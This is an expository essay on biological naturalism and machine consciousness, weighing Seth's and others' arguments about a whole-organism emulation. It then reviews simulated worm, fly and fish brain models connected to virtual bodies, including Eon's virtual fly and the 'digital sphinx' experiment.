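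Biological naturalists don't have to think that everything alive is conscious, so they can deny that oak trees feel anything. They disagree about what consciousness requires. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, de Weerd distinguishes the claim that a conscious system has to be alive from the claim that it needs some particular biological property, such as a metabolism. A machine might have such a property without being alive.

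### How living things keep themselves going

When Ruth has gone too long without a drink, her blood becomes saltier. Cells in her brain detect the change, and her pituitary gland releases a hormone that makes her kidneys hold on to water. She also feels thirsty, so she reaches for the tea. Physiologists call this homeostasis, which means keeping the conditions inside a body within the limits it can survive.

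A thermostat does something similar for a room, so homeostasis alone doesn't separate living things from machines. In the early 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed autopoiesis, or self-production, as the difference. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. The cell continually rebuilds itself this way from what it takes in, whereas a thermostat doesn't make any of its own parts.

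Neither process has to involve feeling, since bacteria manage both. Damasio's theory adds a brain that registers how the regulation is going. He distinguishes emotions, which are bodily reactions such as a racing heart, from feelings, which are experiences of the body's state. Thirst is how a shortage of water feels, and well-being is how it feels when the body is running smoothly. This would explain why feelings are good or bad, since they reflect whether the body is moving towards or away from conditions it can survive. Damasio also thinks the brain is more mixed with the body it senses than an eye is with a cup it sees. Many nerve fibres from the organs lack the fatty insulation other fibres have, so the chemicals around them can alter their signals. In a few places, molecules also pass straight from the blood into the brain.

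Thompson goes further in *Mind in Life* (2007), arguing that life and mind have the same basic organisation. A bacterium swims towards sugar, and the sugar is food only because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. Things can be good or bad for a bacterium because it can die. On this view, an animal's consciousness is a much more elaborate version of the same activity, one of the ways a whole organism regulates its life.

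Damasio holds that feeling depends on the brain's record of bodily regulation, and an accurate emulation of Ruth's brain would include such a record. But Thompson holds that consciousness is part of the regulating itself, and it is much less clear that an emulation does any regulating.

### Seth's doubts about computation

The fullest recent defence of biological naturalism is the neuroscientist Anil Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He suspects that people expect AI to become conscious partly because humans are both intelligent and conscious, so the two seem to go together. Language strengthens this impression. As Seth notes in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), nobody seems to think that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is conscious, even though it works rather like a language model. This is a good reason to distrust first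 impressions of chatbots, but it doesn't refute philosophers' arguments for conscious machines.

Seth argues mainly against computational functionalism. He uses "computation" in the sense Alan Turing defined in 1936, as a procedure that turns one string of symbols into another by following rules. Only the order of the steps matters, so the result is the same whether a step takes a microsecond or a million years, and whichever suitable machine carries it out.

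Seth doubts that brains work like this, because it is hard to separate what they do from what they are made of. Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons may fire partly to prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. A silicon replacement would have no such chemicals. Computers use a lot of energy to keep every 1 a 1, which allows the same program to run on different machines. Brains use far less energy, and Seth concludes that if they compute at all, they probably do what the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton calls mortal computation, which depends on one particular piece of hardware and ends when that hardware does.

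He adds that living things can't pause. They have to keep resisting decay, so their activity takes place in continuous time. This matters for an emulation that needs an hour to model each second of Ruth's life. A computational functionalist would expect her experience to be the same at any speed, but if consciousness depends on physical timing, slowing the model down might remove it.

Brains and computers do differ in these ways, but that doesn't show that the differences matter to consciousness. A neuron that fires to protect itself still sends a signal, and a model could represent the level of harmful chemicals as a number that triggers firing. Seth accepts that computers can approximate such processes, and he says his arguments make computational functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it.

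### From thirst to experience

Seth's positive argument starts from predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals. It goes roughly like this:

1. The brain compares the signals it predicts with the signals it gets, and uses the errors to improve its guesses. What someone consciously perceives is the brain's current best guess.
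2. The brain also makes guesses about the inside of the body, using interoception. These guesses underlie moods and emotions.
3. Their main purpose is control. The brain in effect predicts that Ruth's blood will have a healthy level of salt, and she drinks to make the prediction true.
4. This fits how experiences feel. Sight presents objects in space, which suits finding out what is there, whereas emotions feel good or bad, which suits keeping a body alive.
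5. Regulation doesn't stop at the level of the whole body, because every cell, including every neuron, is also maintaining itself.

To connect the last step to the others, Seth uses the free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Let *s* be the signals reaching the senses, *x* their hidden causes and *q*(*x*) the brain's guess about those causes. The free energy, *F*, is:

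*F* = −ln *p*(*s*) + *D*[*q*(*x*) ‖ *p*(*x* | *s*)]

The first term measures how surprising the signals are according to the brain's model of the world. The second measures how far the brain's guess is from the best guess the signals allow, and it is never less than zero. So *F* is never lower than the surprise, and a brain that can't calculate the surprise directly can still limit it by lowering *F*, either by improving its guess or by acting to change the signals. Over time, a creature that avoids surprising signals stays within the small range of states in which it can live.

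Cells stay within such a range too. Seth therefore suggests that perception, metabolism and autopoiesis all minimise free energy in some shared physical sense, though he admits researchers still dispute this. There might even be a most basic experience, a formless feeling of being alive.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees with Seth's conclusion but thinks this is the wrong way to reach it. A male funnel-web spider spends almost all his life in a den, catching passing prey. He would face fewer surprises if he stayed there, but no female will come to him, so he has to go out into many uncertainties to mate. Seth answered a similar objection by saying that living things must let some things change to keep others the same. Godfrey-Smith points out that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping anything the same, and that the spider is in good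 condition at home. Corals are another problem for the theory. They release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether they chose a good moment, so the benefit of choosing well can't be that their later sensations are more predictable.

This is a strong objection to the idea that everything living things do serves prediction, but a weaker one to the claim that the brain perceives and controls the body by predicting it.

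Other replies to Seth concern the step from regulation to consciousness. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical blog post, quotes the philosopher Matthias Michel, who points out that living bodies also let people digest, fight infections and go on breathing under general anaesthesia. It also quotes Fleming and Shea, who ask whether the properties Seth lists are present only when consciousness is. Seth could answer that unconscious regulation doesn't refute the claim that life is necessary for consciousness, only the claim that it is sufficient. That is true, but it gives no reason to think life is necessary. Human feelings may well be about keeping a body alive, but that doesn't mean every possible experience depends on one.

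### Will machines soon have the same properties?

In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner welcomes Seth's challenge to computational functionalism but doubts that the properties Seth discusses belong only to living things. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle in AI. Some brain-inspired chips work in continuous time, and Hinton proposed mortal computation with industrial uses in mind.

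Biological naturalists therefore face a dilemma. If they name a property that consciousness requires, engineers may soon build a machine that has it. If they keep switching to whichever properties machines still lack, their criteria reflect the current limits of engineering rather than an account of what consciousness requires.

Kleiner's solution is to define biological naturalism as the view that no kind of formal description shared by all conscious organisms captures what makes them conscious. A formal description could be a computer program, a set of equations or any other mathematical object. This view would rule out a conscious emulation of Ruth, since engineers need a formal description to build one. But the view makes consciousness very hard to explain, and it is difficult to see what evidence could show that no such description exists. It is also stricter than Seth's own view, which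 allows for artificial consciousness in machines that are in some sense alive.

Seth sets out five possibilities. The table's right-hand column shows how they would apply to a model of Ruth's whole organism, though these applications are mostly inferred from what he says.

| What consciousness depends on | What a conscious machine would need | Would a model of Ruth on an ordinary computer be conscious? |
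| --- | --- | --- |
| Computation, which produces consciousness as systems get smarter | Enough intelligence | Yes, if it is as intelligent as she is |
| Particular computations, specified by a theory of consciousness | The right design | Yes, if it carries out those computations |
| Computations that only some materials can carry out | Suitable hardware, perhaps brain-like chips | Doubtful |
| Functions that aren't computations, such as those of continuous electrical fields | A material that can perform them | Probably not |
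| The living material itself | To be alive, though not necessarily made of carbon | No |

Seth considers the top row implausible and leans towards the bottom one, though he says his case "is not watertight". He also notes that if computation is enough for consciousness, a virtual body should be as good as any other. The lower the correct row is in the table, the more likely a real body matters.

### What Seth says about brain emulation

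Seth uses "simulation" for any computer model of a process, including what Sandberg and Bostrom would call an emulation. He argues that expecting a whole-brain emulation to be conscious, however detailed, already assumes computational functionalism. He thinks that building the brain's mechanisms themselves at the right level of detail would produce consciousness by definition, but ordinary computer models don't build those mechanisms.

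He also thinks that people who hope to upload their minds come close to contradicting themselves. They expect to need extremely detailed models, but if fine biological detail matters, he argues, that suggests that something other than computation matters. In that case, a person is no more likely to exist in the model than hail is to fall inside a computer that simulates a hailstorm.

The first argument is right, and Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledged something similar. The second is weaker, because a model might need fine detail to get the computation right. If a neuron's response depends on the concentration of calcium in one of its branches, a model that leaves out the calcium will get the response wrong, but the response could still be a computation.

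### Is the model's thirst real?

Suppose engineers are running the model of Ruth's whole organism, and she hasn't drunk anything for a virtual day. The number representing the salt concentration in her blood rises. The modelled pituitary releases its hormone, and the modelled kidneys retain water. The brain model sends commands that move a virtual hand to a virtual cup, she drinks, and the number falls.

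The program has no salt to regulate, but it does regulate a number in the computer's memory. The number stays within limits because other parts of the machine respond when it changes. If an engineer raised it by hand, the program would bring it down again. A film of Ruth drinking also represents regulation, but nothing in the film would respond if somebody interfered with it.

An enactivist can reply that this regulation doesn't matter to the computer doing it. Ruth's brain dies if her blood gets salty enough. If the simulated salt level gets too high, the program may record that the virtual Ruth has died, but the computer is unharmed and the engineers can restart her from a saved copy.

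Engineers could change this by adding a switch that destroys the computer if the number goes too high. The system's survival would then depend on how well it dealt with its thirst. But it would be very odd if adding a switch that never operated made an unconscious model conscious. Thompson could agree, and say that the switch doesn't help because the model still isn't producing its own parts. In that case, having something to lose isn't enough for consciousness, and he needs a separate reason to think a system's producing its own parts matters to experience.

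Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a much simpler computer model of autopoiesis in 1974. On a two-dimensional grid, a catalyst turned particles into links, which joined to form a membrane around the catalyst. When links decayed, new ones could fill the gap, so the membrane maintained itself within the simulation. But Maturana and Varela counted a system as living only if it was autopoietic in physical space. By that standard, even a perfect model of every cell in Ruth's body wouldn't be alive, although the computer running it is a physical object.

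### Storms and calculators

In 1980, Searle remarked that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. Seth uses the same example, along with a model of digestion that digests nothing. A common answer is that some simulations do produce the real thing. A commenter on *contra anil seth on ai consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a simulated calculator adds and multiplies, and that people can play games on an emulated Atari console. Seth accepts cases like these, because what the calculator does is itself a computation.

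Both sides agree that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet, because getting wet requires water. They also agree that a calculator really adds, because adding only requires getting reliably from some numbers to their sum, by any means. We can't tell from either example what being thirsty requires.

Checking whether a simulation's results are useful outside the computer is a reasonable test for intelligence but not for feelings. Nobody can water a garden with virtual rain, but a virtual calculator can help someone work out a real bill. The model of Ruth would likewise give real advice and could find real proofs, which supports the view that intelligence resembles addition. When the model is thirsty, it can produce a real request for water, but that doesn't show whether the model feels anything.

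Another reply is that virtual rain would feel wet to the virtual Ruth. Seth answers that this assumes she can feel, which is the point in dispute. He is right, but the storm example also assumes what it needs to show. Anyone who thinks consciousness is a computation will expect a modelled brain to be like a modelled calculator, which does calculate, so the comparison with a storm will convince only people who already think the material matters.

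Evidence about whether experience depends on the brain's material independently of its organisation would settle this question, but it is hard to get. The biochemist Nick Lane has proposed that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the parts of cells that release energy from food, and the electrical fields they generate. Even if he is right, disrupting mitochondria also changes how neurons behave, so a functionalist can attribute the loss of consciousness to that change. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a drug that removed experience without affecting what any neuron did. But a patient who took it would still talk about their experiences as usual, so nobody would know that it had worked.

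Seth hopes for indirect evidence instead. If facts about life explain why experiences have the features they do, a necessary connection between life and consciousness will be more plausible. Thirst is a promising example, because its unpleasantness makes sense in a creature that has to drink. But a functionalist can accept the same explanation and say that only the control matters, and that a computer could carry it out too.

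### What has to stay the same?

Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma, in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to replace the storm comparison with a more exact test. They distinguish a system that somebody can interpret as a brain from one whose own parts affect each other as a brain's parts do. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to interfere with the parts and see what changed.

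Kanai and Ma illustrate this with a tiny machine. It has two internal variables, *x* and *y*, and an input, *u*, each of which is either 0 or 1. The output is *x*. At each step:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *y*(*t*),  *y*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) ⊕ *u*(*t*)

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two values is 1, and otherwise gives 0. An engineer could copy the machine in several ways:

- A copy with one memory cell for *x* and one for *y* updates both cells at every step. If someone sets *y* to 1, the copy goes on to do what the original would have done.
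- An unfolded copy has a separate component for *y* at every moment, arranged in a long chain. It gives the right outputs until the chain ends, but no single part of it plays the role of *y*. Holding *y* at 1 would mean interfering with a whole series of components.
- A lookup table lists the right output for every possible sequence of inputs, and nothing in it has to correspond to *y* at all.

All three give the same outputs, but only the copy with memory cells has the same internal mechanism. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal organisation, anything with the same organisation will be conscious in the same way, even if people call it a simulation. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They aim to make critics say which part of the organisation a simulation leaves out.

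Since this organisation can include the body and its surroundings, the test also applies if engineers play a brain model the recording of bodily signals. Unlike a virtual body, the recording wouldn't respond if they disturbed the model halfway through. So if the body is part of what matters, playback isn't enough, even when the brain model goes through exactly the same states as it would with a virtual body.

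Kanai and Ma treat metabolism in a similar way. If consciousness requires metabolism, a model without it won't be conscious. But they want biological naturalists to explain what metabolism does for consciousness and whether something else could do it. That is reasonable, but Seth points out that everything most people agree is conscious is also alive, and argues that his view is therefore no more speculative than computational functionalism. This pattern is weak evidence, since nobody has yet built a lifeless system with the organisation of a human brain, but it is a reason not to treat functionalism as the default.

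The test also has a gap, because Kanai and Ma don't say which level of organisation counts. A computer running a model of Ruth has one organisation in its circuits and another in the modelled neurons. Integrated information theory, which measures consciousness by how strongly a system's parts constrain one another as a whole, allows only one level to count. Its supporters argue that a computer could reproduce everything another system does without having the same experience, because its circuits are connected so differently.

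### Could a computer match a frog?

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalists by what they expect computers to be able to do. Some think computers will never match the general abilities of a conscious animal, perhaps because those abilities depend on metabolism. Others think a computer might match them without being conscious, because consciousness depends on finer biological processes.

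Schwitzgebel points out that if frogs are conscious, people in the first group have to believe that no ordinary computer could ever do what a frog does. Computers are not yet very good at controlling a body in a complicated world, but he sees no reason why they couldn't become good at it. A working model of Ruth that could talk, learn and plan as well as she does would be even stronger evidence against this kind of biological naturalism, and would more or less refute it.

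It wouldn't refute the other kind, but people who hold that view have to accept that a conscious creature and an unconscious one could learn, speak and cooperate equally well, which makes it hard to say what consciousness contributes to a mind. Schwitzgebel also argues that intelligent aliens have probably evolved from many different materials, and that it would be suspicious if only creatures made like us were conscious. This is a good argument against requiring carbon, but it is less effective against requiring life, because the aliens would presumably be alive, and Seth already allows for living things made of something else.

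### Robots that have to look after themselves

In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots with something like homeostasis. Most robots pursue goals that people have given them and have no stake in the outcome. Man and Damasio wanted to give robots soft bodies full of sensors, so that they could detect a tear or a strain anywhere and learn which situations lead to damage. They wanted the robots to be vulnerable, because a robot that nothing could harm would have no reason to protect itself. They expected such machines to have equivalents of feelings, and thought researchers could use them to study how feeling works.

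Damasio's theory starts from a body that needs regulating and a system that registers how the regulation is going, and a robot like this would have both. The robot wouldn't have the mixture of nerves and body chemistry that he also considers important, and elsewhere he has argued that feelings depend on what a creature is made of. Seth accepts that a robot with energy needs and a body to protect could have real homeostasis, unlike a computer model. But he doesn't think this amounts to autopoiesis, because the robot would be maintaining parts that somebody else had made.

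Schwitzgebel, in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* (2025), tries to close this gap with an imaginary robot. It runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. When it finds a fault in its leg, it orders a new part, checks that the part is compatible and installs it. If one of its three processors fails, it ejects that one and runs on the others until a replacement arrives. It also repairs cracks in the plastic shell that separates it from its surroundings. Schwitzgebel answers the objection that the robot depends on deliveries by pointing out that people depend on vitamins they can't make. The robot could also assemble parts from simpler components.

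The example shows that a machine could produce and maintain itself in at least a loose sense. But Seth's argument relies on self-maintenance all the way down to the cells that do the thinking. Ruth's neurons rebuild themselves while they work, whereas the robot replaces a processor only after it breaks. Schwitzgebel doesn't see why autopoiesis has to happen at several levels at once, and Seth hasn't given a strong reason.

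Engineers could also put an emulation of Ruth's brain in charge of such a robot. At first her thirst would be misplaced, because the robot needs sunlight rather than water. But if the engineers connected the modelled thirst to the robot's battery, it would signal a real shortage, and she could keep her body running by recharging it. A functionalist could accept this as a new kind of thirst. Thompson and Seth would still have grounds for doubt, since the emulation would run on chips that don't produce or repair themselves.

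They would have fewer grounds if the machine contained living tissue. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth's article, uses hybrids of evolved and engineered materials to argue that we probably can't set convincing limits on what could be conscious. Brain organoids can't hold a conversation, but they are made of living cells, and Seth is more worried that consciousness will appear by accident in them than in any new language model.

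## What have brain models in simulated bodies shown?

Nobody can emulate a human brain yet, with or without a body. Researchers have started with small animals, building computer models from the wiring of worm and fly brains and connecting some of these models to simulated bodies. The results show how much of an animal's behaviour engineers can get from its wiring diagram and how much they have to add, but they are little help in judging whether a virtual Ruth would feel thirsty.

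### A worm that crawls towards food

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published its connectome, or wiring diagram, in 1986, but the worm is still difficult to emulate, partly because the diagram leaves out a lot of what a nervous system does. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate single neurons in worms and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often travelled differently from what the anatomy suggested, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no direct connection with. The wiring also varies between worms, and two of the same sex and age can differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.

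Denham, Ranner and Cohen (2017), in *An integrated neuro-mechanical model of C. elegans locomotion*, wrote that nobody had identified a circuit in the worm that produces the rhythm of forward crawling by itself. Instead, motor neurons seem to respond when the body near them stretches, which keeps the bends going. The rhythm also changes with how viscous the worm's surroundings are. If this is right, a model of the worm's neurons without a body wouldn't produce the normal neural activity for crawling, because the bending of the body helps to generate it. A simulated body would be enough, since it can also stretch.

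The OpenWorm project, which began in 2011, has always included a simulated body. In *OpenWorm*, Sarma and colleagues (2018) called biomechanics a critical component of understanding the worm in its surroundings. But at that point, their simulated neurons sent commands to the body and received no signals back.

Mengdi Zhao and colleagues closed this loop in a 2024 model, BAAIWorm. Its simulated worm has 96 muscles and moves through a simulated fluid where food is unevenly distributed. The amount of food around the worm affects its sensory neurons, the network's activity makes the muscles contract, and the movement changes how much food is around it. The worm zigzags towards the food. The National Biomedical Imaging Center, where Zhao's colleague Lei Ma works, says in *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* that the model simulates all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli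 and colleagues count 136 in the network and list the rest as work still to do.

The neurons in this model are unusually detailed. Each has many small compartments, and the network includes 14 types of ion channel, the pores that let electric charge in and out of a cell. Zhao's team checked five of the model neurons against electrical recordings from real ones. The connectome doesn't give the strengths of the connections, so the team adjusted them until the activity of the whole network resembled recordings from living worms. That resemblance is therefore partly built in rather than predicted. When the team removed the connections between neurons, the worm moved forwards less well, which shows that the connections helped produce the movement.

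Real worms do much more than zigzag towards food. They also sleep, search for mates and learn which smells go with food. *Neuromechanical Modeling of Nematode C. elegans via Modular Integration and Deep Learning* describes another model, which uses the complete connectome and can also crawl backwards and turn. But according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides, a large group of signalling chemicals that can act between cells that aren't directly connected.

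### A fly brain with no body

The fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled its brain with no body at all, and with far simpler neurons than Zhao's. Each neuron is a single point with a voltage, *v*, that changes like this:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀)) / *T*,  d*g*/d*t* = −*g*/*τ*

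Here *g* is the input the neuron is receiving and *V*₀ is its resting voltage, −52 millivolts. The constant *T* sets how quickly the voltage returns to rest, and *τ* sets how quickly the input fades. When another neuron fires, *g* rises by 0.275 millivolts for every synapse between the two if that neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The team inferred which type each neuron was from the chemical it probably releases. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and *v* returns to *V*₀.

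Neuroscientists call this a leaky integrate-and-fire model. All 127,400 neurons follow the same rule and differ only in their wiring. Shiu and colleagues had to choose only one number, the 0.275, because they took the others from earlier work.

The team mostly studied feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with. The taste neurons' inputs and the proboscis motor neurons are both in the brain, so the team could follow a whole circuit from sensing to acting without the rest of the fly. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons strongly enough, a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's wiring.

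The model also made predictions that nobody had tested. One type of taste neuron responds to weak salt, and earlier work suggested that it attracts flies. But in the model, activating these neurons made the proboscis less likely to extend. When Shiu and colleagues used light to activate the same neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar but still responded to strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

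In another case, the model was more accurate than a guess based on synapse counts would have been. Two groups of touch neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron involved in grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78, which might suggest that both activate it. In both the model and recordings from flies, only the first group did so strongly. The second group probably also activates neurons that inhibit the grooming neuron, though the team hadn't yet tested this explanation in flies.

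Of 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. This figure overstates the model's accuracy a little, because many of the predictions were that activating some type of neuron would have no effect on the proboscis, which is true of most types. Without that set of tests, the figure was 84 per cent, which is still very good for such a simple model. The model was least accurate for neurons that inhibit others, because its neurons never fire unless something activates them, so there was often nothing to inhibit. It also did poorly on a neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides.

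These results support part of the brainbound picture, since a model with no body predicted what neurons in a fly would do. But they concern brief reactions that start when a researcher activates some neurons and end when a motor neuron fires. The model leaves out what happens next, when the fly extends its proboscis, tastes the food and decides whether to keep eating.

### How Eon gave the fly a body

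In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking towards banana slices, stopping to clean dust off itself, then walking on and starting to eat. Shiu had joined the company by then, and the fly's brain was mainly the 2024 model. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives the model's size as about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A different group had published the body, which has 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics program calculates the forces on it.

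The brain and body take turns:

1. Something happens to the body in the virtual world. If a leg touches food, the program activates the brain model's sugar-sensing neurons. If virtual dust builds up, it activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how its neurons respond.
3. The program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Two of them determine how much the fly turns, another determines its forward speed, and others start grooming. For feeding, the program reads a motor neuron of the proboscis.
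4. Separate control programs convert these few signals into movements of the joints. Training had taught them to imitate the movements of real flies.
5. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the cycle starts again.

Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is a good one, because the brain model affects where the fly goes and when it stops, while the trained programs control how its six legs move. Realistic leg movements in the video are therefore not evidence that the brain model is realistic.

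Connecting the brain model to the simulated body was harder than running them side by side, because a connectome doesn't show how strongly a given amount of sugar should activate a taste neuron, or how sharply the fly should turn when a steering neuron fires 50 times a second. Eon's team chose these values by hand and describes them as somewhat arbitrary. Recordings of descending neurons in moving flies could replace some of the guesses. Eon also thinks the 15 milliseconds between exchanges may be too long for some behaviours.

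Eon acknowledges other limits. The simulated fly has a model of the visual system, but the company calls its signals "somewhat 'decorative'" because they hardly affect what the fly does. The neurons lack the branching shapes and varied chemistry of real ones. Hormones, learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, whereas a real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it has just eaten. The program uses only a handful of the more than one thousand descending neurons.

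### Was it an upload?

Before Eon published these details, its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross had posted about the fly on X, and the news had spread widely. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse's brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years, and eventually a human's. It also noted that the brain model was already public, but the new part, its connection to the body, was not. Some people described the fly as an upload, as if a particular fly had moved into a computer.

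The fly brain model has some features of an emulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues define it, because it includes nearly all of the brain's neurons and uses real wiring. But its connections never change with experience and it has no neuromodulation, both of which put it at the simulation end of the scale. Even a much better model wouldn't obviously be a copy of one fly's mind, because it would contain what the fly had learned only if the wiring and the inferred properties of the neurons captured it.

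Eon says its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. It calls the fly a platform for research and demonstration, which is a fair description and a much more modest one than "upload".

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In August 2026, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington published a deliberately absurd version of the same kind of model. In *The digital sphinx*, they gave a simulated fly's body the nervous system of a worm. Worms have no legs, and they have fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs. Yet the resulting creature walked much like a real fly, with realistic joint angles and coordination between its legs.

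The fly body had 148 sensors measuring the positions and movements of its legs and body. Brunton and colleagues connected these sensors at random to the worm's 82 sensory neurons, so a signal about a leg might reach a neuron that detects smells in a worm. They left the worm's own connections unchanged. They also added an artificial neural network, called the motor decoder, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's 42 leg actuators.

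All the learning happened in this decoder. The team trained it by deep reinforcement learning, in which a network tries many actions and adjusts itself to get more reward. Here, the decoder was rewarded for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. The worm's neurons only had to produce activity varied enough for the decoder to use. As the legs moved in a cycle, signals from them made the neurons' activity cycle too, and the decoder learned to turn that activity into steps.

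Brunton and colleagues concluded that "behavioral fidelity is achievable without biological fidelity". A model might walk perfectly because its brain is accurate, or because someone trained an adaptable network to compensate for an inaccurate one. Even an accurate brain and an accurate body can make a meaningless model if the connection between them is wrong.

The three reviewers for the journal eLife mostly agreed with this warning, but some of their objections are serious. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have done just as well as the worm's connectome. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and one reviewer asked them to try random and shuffled wiring. Two reviewers pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder may have been using a real ability of the worm's circuits to produce rhythms. If so, the model is more meaningful than its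 makers say. One of these two reviewers suspected that it would be harder to get a similar result with a behavior such as navigating by sight, and also asked how anyone would have known the model was useless if it hadn't been designed that way.

One way to test whether a brain model affects behavior is to compare it with a deliberately damaged version. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled their model's connections, the proboscis stopped responding. The same test on Eon's fly would show whether it still reached the food with its wiring scrambled. It might well not, because Eon tied turning and speed to particular neurons, while the sphinx's decoder could use any activity it received. The brain in Eon's fly may therefore affect its behavior, but the sphinx shows that lifelike walking isn't a reason to think so.

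### How much does the brain control?

Most of the control of the fly's body may happen in the part that Eon replaced with trained programs. Earlier connectomes covered either the brain or the nerve cord, and the neurobiologist Rachel Wilson compared them to "a brain in a vat" in The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. In June 2026, Wilson and many others published a connectome in Nature that joins the two in a single female fly. It has about 160,000 neurons, and 155 people spent three and a half years correcting errors in the computer's tracing.

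Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, also identified most of the types of neuron that link the nervous system to the rest of the body, including those for muscles, glands and internal organs. They then estimated how strongly each neuron could influence every other one by calculating how much of a steady signal fed into it would reach the others. They gave more weight to connections that made up a larger share of the receiving neuron's inputs.

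In the fly, most groups of neurons that control a body part get their strongest influence from sensors in the same part. For instance, the motor neurons of the pharynx, or throat, respond most to sensors in the pharynx. When the throat moves, the sensors' signals change, which changes the next movement. Weaker long-distance connections link these local loops and could let a full crop, where the fly stores food, slow swallowing.

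Ascending and descending neurons, which run between the brain and the nerve cord, form groups that seem to be linked to particular behaviours, such as walking, feeding or escaping from threats. Some groups could override others. Bates and colleagues compare this arrangement to the layers in Brooks's robots. The brain regions most involved in navigation and in learning about smells have little influence on the neurons that control the body. The team suggests that these regions supervise some actions, and that flies can do many things without them.

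This supports embodied cognition as a theory of control, and Bates and colleagues present it that way. It also makes Eon's car seem less like a real fly. The new connectome has more descending neurons (1,316) than neurons that act on the body (1,031), so the brain's signals to the body are probably far more varied than those a driver sends through a steering wheel and two pedals. The fly's equivalent of the engine is also full of loops between sensing and acting.

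All of this rests on anatomy, though. The influence scores don't distinguish excitation from inhibition, and the team writes that the scores "do not demonstrate functional connections". So far, the researchers have identified the neurons on both sides of only 18 per cent of the synapses. Martha Bhattacharya, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, told The Transmitter that the anatomy might not always predict how the fly behaves. The worm experiment by Randi's group is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

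A weak influence can have a large effect. A driver's hands supply almost none of the force that moves a car, but they steer it. Wilson calls it a mystery how the fly's cognitive regions affect its behaviour so much through such weak connections. The connectome is evidence that the brain doesn't control every movement in detail, but the brain may still direct the fly's overall behaviour.

### Other flies, fish and rodents

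Unlike the worm, the fly may have a circuit that can keep its walking rhythm going without the body. In 2025, a team led by Sarah Pugliese simulated the fly's nerve cord and identified a circuit that could generate the rhythm. The team included Brunton and John Tuthill, who both worked on the digital sphinx. So they accept models built from connectomes, but they want the connections to the body to match the biology and the models to make predictions that experiments can test.

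In another 2025 model, by Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues, trained networks control a simulated fly, which walks and flies realistically in response to simple steering commands. The model is useful for studying how a fly's body works but, like the sphinx, provides little evidence about a fly's brain.

Researchers have compared a simulated fish with a robotic one. Young zebrafish swim to keep their place when the scene around them drifts, which stops a current from carrying them away. Xiangxiao Liu and colleagues built a model of this behaviour, simZFish, using earlier recordings of 3,070 neurons from 12 fish. The model has two cameras for eyes and a body with seven segments. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, both the simulated fish and a physical robot could hold their position in moving water by sight alone. This supports the view that a virtual body can do the same job as a real one,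 at least for a simple reflex. But each unit in the model represents a whole group of neurons, and the model doesn't use a connectome because nobody has finished one for the zebrafish.

Mammals are much further off. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely mapped is a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It has roughly as many neurons as a whole fly brain but is only about 0.2 per cent of the mouse's brain by volume. Eon's plan for a whole mouse would require far more wiring data than anyone has now.

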